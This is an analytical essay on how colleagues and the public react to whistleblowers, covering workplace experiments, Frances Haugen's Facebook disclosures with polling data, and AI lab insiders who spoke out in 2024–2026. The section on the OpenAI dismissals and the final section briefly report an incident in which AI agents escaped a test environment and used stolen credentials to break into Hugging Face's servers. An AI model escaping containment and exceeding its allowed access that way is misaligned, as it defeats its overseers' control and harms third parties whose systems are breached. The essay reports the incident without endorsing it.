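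The effect was much weaker in answers to the survey's hypothetical questions. Among 33,755 employees, willingness to report differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between the least and most cohesive teams. Cohesion may matter more when employees are deciding whether to report an actual colleague, although people who have seen wrongdoing may also differ from those who have not.

These findings could explain why earlier studies got different results. The review *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* lists three studies that linked cohesion to greater willingness to report and one that linked it to less willingness. Studies that do not separate teammates from outsiders could produce either result, depending on whom participants had in mind.

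Bergemann and Aven studied whether employees decide to report wrongdoing, not how teams treat those who do. But if employees predict their teammates' reactions correctly, a whistleblower would face the most hostility for exposing their own close-knit department, while that department might defend them for exposing another one.

### Why people nearby react differently

Colleagues may have more to lose than the public. Van Houwelingen and colleagues point out that whistleblowing usually benefits a broader group than it damages. A recall of Marta's heaters would make thousands of customers slightly safer, but her department could lose its budget and several people could lose their jobs. Rothbard found that objectors met less hostility when they explained how wrongdoing endangered the organization, which fits this account because colleagues share that danger.

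Past losses cannot explain most of the vetoes in Reuben and Stephenson's experiment. At the first vote, six of the eight voters had never been in a group with the candidate, so the candidate's reports had cost them nothing. They could still have feared future losses. Habitual liars had reason to, but honest voters did only if they expected to start lying.

Colleagues may also resent whistleblowers for threatening their self-image, which is the idea behind do-gooder derogation. This could help explain the coldness toward objectors in the experiments by Wellman and colleagues, where most participants had gone along with the practice. But Reuben and Stephenson's honest voters had reason to feel guilty only if they had seen lies and not reported them.

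*The lost good self* (2019) uses the crisis at Donnelly's hospital to develop a psychoanalytic version of this idea. It proposes that staff who care about their work may hate a whistleblower because she unconsciously represents the good part of themselves that they have lost. If so, nurses should resent whistleblowers more than people with no moral commitment to their jobs would, but the paper does not measure anyone's resentment.

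Loyalty best explains why cohesion had opposite effects in the federal survey. Guilt about keeping quiet would not obviously make close-knit teams more willing to report outsiders, although a team that wanted to protect its budget might behave the same way. Research on generosity also supports a role for loyalty. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of helping, reports that Americans generally judged people more negatively for helping a stranger instead of a relative, even though helping strangers usually looks good. But loyalty to the accused cannot explain why Reuben and Stephenson's voters rejected people who had reported strangers.

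That result suggests that it is easier to approve of whistleblowers from a distance. Someone who tells a pollster that whistleblowers deserve protection does not have to work with one. The voters from other groups also had no part in the original dispute, but they would have to live with the consequences of admitting the candidate, and most chose not to. The researchers did not ask them whether reporting lies was right, but many might have said yes if that had been the only question.

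None of the four explanations fits all the results. The experiment with strangers suggests that people can shun a whistleblower even when loyalty and past losses play no part, but the federal survey suggests that loyalty still affects who gets reported. The self-image explanation has the least direct evidence from workplaces.

### Does the gap come from asking different questions?

Polls measure average public support for whistleblowers in general, while workplace surveys collect whistleblowers' accounts of what happened to them, which can depend on one person's behavior. Suppose that 95 percent of employees approve of whistleblowers and 5 percent would retaliate against one. If a whistleblower has 12 colleagues, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being hostile, the probability that at least one will retaliate is 1 - 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Retaliation can therefore be common even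 when nearly all colleagues approve of whistleblowers, especially if the hostile person is a manager.

Surveys of the public and surveys of colleagues cover different cases. The public mostly hears about serious wrongdoing that turned out to be real, whereas colleagues deal with every report, including petty and mistaken ones. Colleagues may also know things that a newspaper reader does not, such as whether the whistleblower had been feuding with the person accused.

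Some evidence suggests that the gap would remain if the same people answered both questions. In *Don't be a rat* (2024), 92 young adults and 137 adolescents described a time when they had seen another student cheat, and considered hypothetical cases. They judged reporting morally right, but social concerns, such as getting a reputation as a snitch, still discouraged it. Like Owen's answers about Marta, their views were consistent, because reporting can be right without being welcome.

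Pacilli and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They found that people judged whistleblowers more harshly if the accused group mattered to them. Across their studies, they measured overall impressions, emotions and intended behavior toward the whistleblower, so the difference does not depend on comparing a poll about principles with a survey about mistreatment. But how much a group matters to someone reflects several things at once, including loyalty, possible losses and concern for the group's reputation.

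In a fair test, researchers would give all participants the same facts about Marta's disclosure, including the evidence, the danger and the route she chose. They would randomly assign participants to be her colleagues in a laboratory company or to watch from outside. They would also vary which colleagues had known about the false results and which stood to lose money. All participants would then rate her character, say whether the law should protect her and decide, with real earnings at stake, whether to admit her to a new team.

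If outsiders praised Marta but rejected her as often as her colleagues did, the gap between praise and rejection would mostly reflect the difference between giving an opinion of her and working with her. If colleagues also rated her character lower than outsiders did, being close to the case would have changed their judgment. Comparing the colleagues with one another would then show whether guilt or money made the difference.

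## Public reception of technology whistleblowers before frontier AI

Employees of other technology companies spoke out before AI lab insiders did, and pollsters covered one case, at Facebook (now Meta), in unusual detail. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in May 2021. In some of them, Facebook's own researchers reported that Instagram, which the company owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Others concerned misinformation and political division.

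Haugen was in contact with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter by early 2021, and the newspaper began publishing stories based on the documents that September, without naming her. Around the same time, her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, accusing Facebook of misleading investors. KFF Health News' *Outing Herself, Whistleblower Says Facebook 'Optimizes' Misinformation* (2021) recounts that she revealed her identity on the television program *60 Minutes* on October 3. Two days later, she testified to a Senate subcommittee. Most people would therefore have encountered her through the media rather than through the complaints.

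Because of the documents, people did not have to rely on Haugen's word. The documents also showed that employees had already raised some of the problems inside the company, which partly explained why she had not simply told her managers. Facebook replied that she had misrepresented its research. It also pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, attacking her expertise more than her motives.

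### Recognition, belief and approval

Different public reactions to a case like this are easy to confuse. People could have heard of Haugen without approving of her, approved of her without changing their minds about Facebook, or come to think worse of Facebook without wanting the government to regulate it.

Recognition is the easiest aspect of public reception to measure. For its *National Tracking Poll #2110047* (2021), Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults between October 8 and 12 how much they had seen, read or heard about several recent events. The table combines the responses "a lot" and "some".

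| Event | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* report on Instagram and teenagers | 43% | 52% | 35% | 38% |
| Facebook executive's testimony in reply | 39% | 47% | 34% | 37% |
| Former employee's testimony | 57% | 65% | 50% | 57% |

More people had heard about Haugen's testimony than about the newspaper report that first revealed the research. The difference was 19 points among Republicans and 13 among Democrats, so the testimony may have reached people who had missed the report. But the report was older, and some people may have forgotten it. The pollsters called Haugen "a whistleblower who formerly worked for Facebook", so the results don't show how many people would have recognized her name.

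In Leger's *North American Tracker* (2021), 59 percent of 1,000 Americans said the whistleblower's claims were true, 17 percent said they were not, and 24 percent had not heard of the case, so 78 percent of those who had heard of it believed her. The true share may be lower because the question had no "not sure" option for people who had heard the claims but could not judge them.

The question also combined several claims, including that Facebook knew it was a threat to democracy and harmed young people's mental health. Only 47 percent of the same Americans agreed that Facebook threatens democracy, so at least 12 percent called the claims true without agreeing with that one. They may have been thinking mainly of mental health, since 62 percent agreed that Facebook harms young people's mental health.

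Neither poll measured whether people thought Haugen was a good person or had been right to copy the documents. The closest result is in Morning Consult's *Facebook’s Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021), where 68 percent favored making Facebook publish its internal research. These respondents wanted the public to have this kind of information, but some may still have objected to an employee taking it. Americans made the same distinction in 2013, when more approved of newspapers publishing Snowden's documents than of Snowden handing them over.

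### Opinion of Facebook and of regulation

There is little sign that Haugen's disclosures made Facebook much less popular. Shortly after her testimony, Leger found that 44 percent of Americans had a positive opinion of Facebook and 42 percent a negative one. At the end of October, the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2021) found an almost identical split among registered voters, with 44 percent positive and 45 percent negative.

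Those polls have no matching figures from before the disclosures, but opinion of the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offers a rough comparison. Accountable Tech's *America’s Views on Big Tech, Facebook Boycott, Mark Zuckerberg* (2020) found that unfavorable views of him outnumbered favorable ones by 36 percentage points in July 2020. Leger found a gap of 33 points in October 2021. Accountable Tech campaigns against big technology companies, and the two polls' different samples and questions could hide a modest change. A six-hour outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp the day before the testimony would also make it hard to attribute any change to Haugen.

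An earlier disclosure seems to have hurt Facebook more. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm where he had worked, had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. In a poll of 577 registered voters about a week later, 30 percent viewed Facebook favorably and 48 percent unfavorably (Common Dreams, 2018). The same polling group had found 37 percent favorable and 36 percent unfavorable the previous September, so Facebook's net rating had dropped by 19 points.

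Some of that drop may have had other causes, because Congress had questioned Facebook about Russian propaganda during those six months. But distrust lasted through the year. A November poll for Fortune (2018) found that 22 percent of Americans trusted Facebook with their personal information, compared with 39 percent for Apple and 49 percent for Amazon.

Haugen may have had less effect because many people already thought badly of the company. Accountable Tech reported that Zuckerberg's net rating had fallen by 63 points in the four years before July 2020. Similarly, Onishi found that the Partygate scandal barely changed opposition supporters' opinion of a government they already disliked.

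Polls on regulation are more common but hard to compare. Quinnipiac University's *Democratic Spending Bills Retain Majority Support* (2021) reports a poll that ended the day before Haugen testified. Edwards-Levy and Agiesta's *Three out of four adults think Facebook is making society worse* covers a CNN poll from a month later and gives results only for Facebook. *Regulating Facebook*, a study by Grow Progress, a firm that tests political messages, also gives results only for Facebook. Only Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S* (2022) compares answers from before and after the disclosures.

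| Date | Source | Subject of the question | Want more regulation | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Pew Research Center | Major technology companies | 56% | Conservative Republicans 59%, liberal Democrats 70% |
| October 1–4, 2021 | Quinnipiac University | Social media platforms | 45% | Republicans 36%, Democrats 59% |
| November 1–4, 2021 | Edwards-Levy and Agiesta | Facebook | 53% | Republicans 48%, Democrats 55% |
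| November 16, 2021 | Grow Progress | Facebook | 44% | Almost no difference |
| April 25–May 1, 2022 | Pew Research Center | Major technology companies | 44% | Conservative Republicans 35%, liberal Democrats 58% |

Quinnipiac asked about "social media platforms like Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube", while CNN asked about Facebook alone, so the difference between Quinnipiac's 45 percent and CNN's 53 percent doesn't show that Haugen won people over. When Quinnipiac asked about regulation again in mid-October, people split 47 to 45 percent, according to The Hill's *70 percent of Americans say Facebook, Twitter do more harm than good*. The wording seems to have changed between the two Quinnipiac polls, so comparing them is also a poor guide to the effect of the testimony.

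Support for regulation fell by 12 points over a year that included Haugen's disclosures, according to Pew. She probably did not cause the fall. It was steepest among conservative Republicans, at 24 points, and by 2022 Pew found that 92 percent of Republicans thought social media sites probably censored political views. Elon Musk was also trying to buy Twitter at the time, promising to moderate it less. Still, the figures suggest that a whistleblower can be widely believed without producing lasting support for new rules. *U.S. Attitudes Toward Tech Regulation Don't Always Fit Partisan Boxes* (Hendrix, 2022) suggests that Americans had not needed Haugen's evidence to form their views.

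### Why Haugen drew support from both parties

Politicians from both parties praised Haugen's testimony. Unlike the Ukraine whistleblower, who accused a president, she accused a company that neither party had an obvious reason to defend. Her disclosures also concerned children. In Quinnipiac's poll just before the testimony, 78 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats said social media platforms were bad for teenagers.

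Although Republicans in the same poll were more likely than Democrats to see a harm, they were much less willing to have the government regulate the platforms. The party gap over regulation was 23 points, compared with 7 points in CNN's poll. The smaller gap in CNN's poll could mean that the testimony brought the parties together, or that Republicans were more comfortable regulating Facebook than social media in general.

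The parties also had different complaints about the companies, even before Haugen became publicly known. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook and Twitter have a problem* (2020) describes a poll in which people from both parties wanted regulation to limit political bias, while Democrats also wanted the companies to restrict false content. *Strong bipartisan support for regulation of tech & social media* (Zdunkewicz, 2021) reports a June 2021 poll for two advocacy groups in which both parties' voters thought the companies had too much political influence, but "for different reasons". One of those reasons appears in Pew's 2022 survey, in which 71 percent of Republicans thought major technology companies favored liberal views, compared with 26 percent of Democrats.

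Democrats may therefore have welcomed Haugen's evidence about misinformation, while Republicans may have welcomed proof that a company they distrusted was harming children. But these polls measured opinions of technology companies, not people's reasons for believing Haugen. Leger did not publish a party breakdown of belief in her claims, so its poll does not show whether Republicans and Democrats believed her equally.

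If their reasons differed, the agreement was fragile. A Republican who feared censorship could agree that Instagram hurt teenagers, then turn against Haugen after learning that she wanted more oversight of what Facebook promoted. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, critics called her a "trojan horse" for censorship and pointed to her ties with left-leaning consultants and activists.

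### A test of the attack on Haugen's motives

Grow Progress and Strategic Victory Fund, a progressive political group, tested this kind of attack in a randomized experiment with 1,199 adults in November 2021. Some participants read a message by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, and a comparison group read an unrelated message. Shapiro called Haugen "a partisan activist", mentioned her donations to Democrats, and linked her to the lawyers who had represented the Ukraine whistleblower. He ended by urging Congress to reject her call for "burdensome" regulation.

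Support for regulating Facebook was 10 points lower among people who had read the attack than in the comparison group. It was 20 points lower among Trump voters but hardly different among Biden voters. This is the pattern one would expect from partisan motivated reasoning, but the estimate for Trump voters is imprecise. If the experiment's six groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, including perhaps 70 Trump voters, so the true effect on Trump voters could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points.

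The experiment also can't show whether the attack on Haugen's motives caused the effect, because the same message argued against regulation and Trump voters may have responded to that. A third group that read only the argument against regulation would have helped. Grow Progress also didn't ask participants what they thought of Haugen, so some could have changed their minds about regulation without thinking any less of her.

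Four other groups read the attack and then a message in favor of regulation. One group's message came from Roger Wicker, a Republican senator, who described the harm to teenagers. Among Trump voters in that group, support returned to at least its level in the comparison group. Wicker credited *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing the company's research and never mentioned Haugen, so Republicans could accept the evidence without taking her side. No group read his message alone, so it might have raised support just as much among people who had not read the attack. Still, the result hints that documents can keep a disclosure credible even when people doubt the person who made it.

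### Four other technology whistleblowers

Other technology whistleblowers had different evidence and faced different accusations. Besides Wylie, the best known include Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security. Tyler Shultz worked at Theranos, a company that falsely claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood.

| Whistleblower | Route | Evidence | What critics alleged | Reaction |
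|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Wylie, 2018 | Newspapers and British authorities, then lawmakers | Emails, contracts and other records | Business rivalry, since he had left to start a competing firm | Facebook's ratings fell, and Cambridge Analytica closed within two months |
| Sophie Zhang, 2020 | Managers, then a memo to colleagues that reached the press | Her own account of her work, with internal records | Facebook disputed her account and said it had fired her for poor performance | Press coverage, but much less than Haugen received |
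| Peiter Zatko, 2022 | Executives, then regulators and Congress, then the press | A long written complaint with supporting documents | Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and called his timing opportunistic | Senators from both parties invited him to testify and took his claims seriously |
| Tyler Shultz, 2014–2015 | The company's founder, a state regulator under a false name, and *The Wall Street Journal* | Test data and what he had seen in the laboratory | Theranos said he misunderstood the science and accused him of revealing trade secrets | Sympathetic portrayals in a book and on television |

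The reactions in the last column come mostly from politicians and journalists, so they are weak evidence of public opinion. Even the polls about Facebook after Wylie's disclosure do not show whether people approved of him. He had helped build the system he exposed, and some people may have been angry with both him and Facebook.

The companies questioned these people's competence at least as often as their motives. Accusing a fired employee of poor performance can do both, because it also suggests that the employee wants revenge. Critics could also point to the timing of Zatko's complaint, which seemed to help Musk as he tried to back out of buying Twitter. Later events helped Shultz's reputation. Regulators found serious problems in Theranos's laboratory, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, after which few people could still say that Shultz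 had misunderstood the science.

All five whistleblowers are famous, so their cases are a poor guide to what is typical. Haugen's case shows that a whistleblower who goes to the press can still be believed by most people who hear about her, but not that this is common. Her case is consistent with the hospital experiment, in which going to the press lowered ratings of the whistleblower's character, because people can believe a claim without admiring the person who made it. The experiment also assigned the route at random, whereas Haugen chose to go to the press, perhaps because she knew that her evidence was strong.

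Haugen and Zhang are the closest comparison because they left the same company less than a year apart. Before writing the memo that van Houwelingen and colleagues discuss, Zhang spent much of her time pressing managers to stop politicians from misusing the platform. She also turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 that would have restricted what she could say about the company. People who cared most about internal reporting and personal sacrifice should have found her at least as admirable as Haugen.

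Haugen became far better known than Zhang. She had thousands of pages of documents, professional help with publicity and a story about American teenagers, while many of Zhang's examples came from countries such as Honduras and Azerbaijan. Any of these differences could explain the gap in attention, and people who had heard of both women may have admired them equally.

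## AI lab insiders: cases and polls since 2024

AI lab insiders have mostly asked the public to believe a forecast, whereas Frances Haugen could show people what Facebook's own researchers had already found. Since 2024, lab insiders have resigned in protest and signed open letters, and in October 2026 three of them lost their jobs at OpenAI for reasons still in dispute. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI over the same period, but they do not seem to have asked what people think of the employees who speak out.

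### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, mostly forecasting how AI would develop, and announced his resignation in April 2024. On May 11, he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, he expected to lose shares he had already earned, which made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. News organizations valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

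On May 17, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such agreements, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. More than 500 people may have signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said the company would not cancel anyone's vested (fully earned) shares. He said he had not known that the agreements allowed this, but Vox reported that he and other OpenAI leaders had approved the provisions. The company then dropped the promise of silence from its standard agreements and released most former employees from it.

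Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his shares, though he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage, while the law offered him little protection.

OpenAI may have changed course within days because the agreements were past conduct and anyone who saw a copy could check what they required. The right-to-warn letter, which Kokotajlo helped organize the next month, dealt mainly with future dangers and drew a much vaguer reply. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In July, whistleblowers from the company complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators. Five senators also wrote to Altman. The commission has not announced any action.

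### The warnings of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Only 13 people had signed the right-to-warn letter two years earlier, and a company can dismiss 13 critics as disgruntled more easily than 1,100. But requesting a new policy is closer to Marta proposing a better heater than to whistleblowing as Near and Miceli define it.

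Six weeks later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Common Dreams reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade.

Several other researchers publicly agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could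 kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who had also left DeepMind, after seven years there, was more worried about how much power the labs were gaining.

These replies confirmed what Coxon had reported about his colleagues' beliefs. They could not confirm that the beliefs were right.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The interview's headline still called him a whistleblower, as did Common Dreams. A newsroom following the Associated Press's 2013 advice would have avoided the word, because he had not exposed established wrongdoing. Jubb's definition fits him better, because it includes wrongdoing that the whistleblower only anticipates.

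### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI began with an incident that the company revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

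By October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported claims that some material had gone to an outside safety organization. A week later, both sides gave their accounts publicly, and Chan (2026) reported them for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done.

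Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's internal and external statements about the dismissals would discourage employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

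Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to make OpenAI safer, and the company may have enforced it more strictly against them than it would have against others. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without seeing the policy and the material the researchers shared. Until then, they have to weigh OpenAI's statement that its work requires "a high degree of trust" against Balesni's belief that the three lost their jobs for putting safety first.

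Korbak's conversations with METR do not fit any of the three usual routes for a disclosure, because METR is an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in, not a regulator or a newspaper. No experiment seems to have tested how observers judge an employee who says too much to an evaluator hired by the employer. Legal protection is also unclear. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies from retaliation, although some statutes cover particular industries. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not cover talking to an evaluator either, unless a court treated it as internal reporting.

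### Evidence, cost and motive

| Episode | Route | Evidence offered | Personal cost | Past conduct or future risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Online forum and press, then a regulator | The agreements themselves | Kokotajlo risked up to $2 million but apparently kept it | Past conduct |
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | Open letter | Signatories' experience inside the companies | None known from signing | Mostly future risk |
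| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Open letter | Number of employees who signed | None known from signing | Future risk |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Social media, then press interviews | His account of colleagues' beliefs, which several confirmed | His job and unvested Anthropic shares | Mostly future risk |
| OpenAI dismissals, October 2026 | Disputed contact with an evaluator, then an open letter | The researchers' own account | Three jobs | Past conduct, with concern about future monitoring |

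Some of the clues to these people's motives conflict. Kokotajlo said he had refused to sign in order to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He added that he was unsure what he wanted to say and a bit scared of media attention, which suggests he was not seeking fame. But he now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, so a critic could argue that he has since built a career on his warnings.

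Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He could have waited, so his resignation is better evidence of his motives than a dismissal would be. But the value of the shares is unknown, and he still owned equity in OpenAI. Someone who knew only about that equity might suspect him of attacking Anthropic to help OpenAI, although he condemned both companies. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares by then.

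People could also question how much he knew because his stay was short, as Facebook did with Haugen. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) mentions three years "at the lab", which may include his time at OpenAI.

Moves between companies are also ambiguous evidence of motive. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the right-to-warn letter, also work there now. Their criticism of OpenAI could have benefited a future employer. But a researcher who thinks one company is careless has an honest reason to join another that seems more careful, and only a few companies build advanced AI systems.

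Insiders who stay at their labs can also look suspicious. Neel Nanda signed the right-to-warn letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and now leads a research team there. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he agreed with Coxon. People may see them as responsible insiders, or ask why they keep working on something they consider so dangerous. Having taken part in wrongdoing counts against a whistleblower, and many AI lab insiders helped build the technology they warn about. Those who worked only on safety, however, can say they were trying to prevent the harm.

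### What pollsters have not asked

No published poll or experiment seems to have directly measured whether Americans approve of AI whistleblowers or want the law to protect them. None seems to compare trust in AI companies' employees with trust in executives, academics or government officials. Lacking such evidence, the National Whistleblower Center cites the 2020 Marist poll, which covered fraud in companies and government programs, to show that the public supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. People who support those who report fraud may well also support an engineer who reports a dangerous model, but the poll cannot show whether they would support one who predicts a catastrophe.

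View counts for Coxon's warning are a poor substitute for polling. Fortune describes his posts as seen by 100 million people, and Mills counted more than 115 million views of his resignation post. But one person can account for many views, and people can scroll past a post without reading or believing it. Within a week of Haugen's testimony, Morning Consult asked people how much they had heard about it, but nobody seems to have published a similar question about Coxon.

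YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry worried that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. Very few people in the industry have worked at a leading AI lab, so the similar figures are only weak evidence that insiders like Coxon's colleagues are no more alarmed than anyone else.

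A survey experiment could fill much of the gap. Participants would all read the same warning about an AI model, randomly attributed to the company's chief executive, a current employee, a former employee who had given up shares, a university professor or a government official. They would then say how likely they thought the danger was, what they thought had motivated the speaker, and whether the company should be able to punish an employee for giving the warning.

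### Distrust of companies and worry about AI

Polls show that many Americans already distrust the companies that insiders criticize. The table includes results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI)'s *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). AIPI campaigns for AI regulation. Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey.

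| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot or some 24%, not much or none 74% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Whom the AI industry's proposed regulations are mainly designed to benefit | Companies 43%, the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The same | Whom they trust more to determine whether a model is safe | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
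| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Who should lead on safety standards | Government 62%, companies 24% |

Insiders who accuse a company of putting profit before safety are therefore telling most people something they already suspect. But people who distrust executives may not trust employees either, since employees work for the same companies and often own shares in them. A large number of people in Verasight's survey gave no opinion, which suggests that many Americans have not followed these disputes closely.

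People who distrust AI executives do not necessarily worry most about AI. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a survey for CNBC in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to act responsibly with AI. Roughly 70 percent distrusted Altman. Yet in AIPI's poll, voters of the same age were the least concerned about AI, at 41 percent, compared with 73 percent of those 65 or older. Some young people may think executives exaggerate the dangers, and if so, they might be equally skeptical of an employee who gives the same warnings.

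Most Americans share the insiders' general concern. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

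This concern is broad but not very deep. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. That group was hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

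### Is concern about AI becoming partisan?

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent.

Some politicians have also made the insiders' warnings a partisan issue. Bernie Sanders, a progressive senator, cited them in September 2026 while promoting a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, also used them to argue for a pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan for safety legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves.

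Sacks was accusing an executive, and many Americans share his suspicion (43 percent in Verasight's poll). The charge is harder to make against an insider who has given up shares, but critics could still claim that the warnings help the company by making its products sound powerful. Coxon seems to have expected this, since he insisted in his resignation post that the danger was "not a marketing stunt".

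Voters differ much less over what to do than over how worried they are. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders's proposal, which would also ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it, including 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. That 9-point gap is far smaller than the gap of at least 61 points over protecting the Ukraine whistleblower's identity. The poll results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so they are not evidence that he persuaded anyone.

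Politicians of both parties have also backed protection for AI whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold point out that Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans behind the House version of the bill, had led an effort to stop states from regulating AI. Even some libertarian commentators who usually oppose AI regulation reacted favorably to California's whistleblower provisions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the committee handling the Senate bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The bill has still not left committee.

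Whether conservatives find a warning convincing may depend on the reasons given for it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The first round tested a message that cited warnings of catastrophe from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

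In the second round, the researchers replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible, and conservatives reluctantly accepted some government regulation.

Focus groups are small, and the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason the second script worked better. That script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber. The researchers did not test a warning from an employee. Conservatives might trust an engineer who had quit more than a chief executive, or might reject both as conjecture. Still, the results suggest that an insider would persuade more people by describing something an AI system has already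 done than by citing what experts fear.
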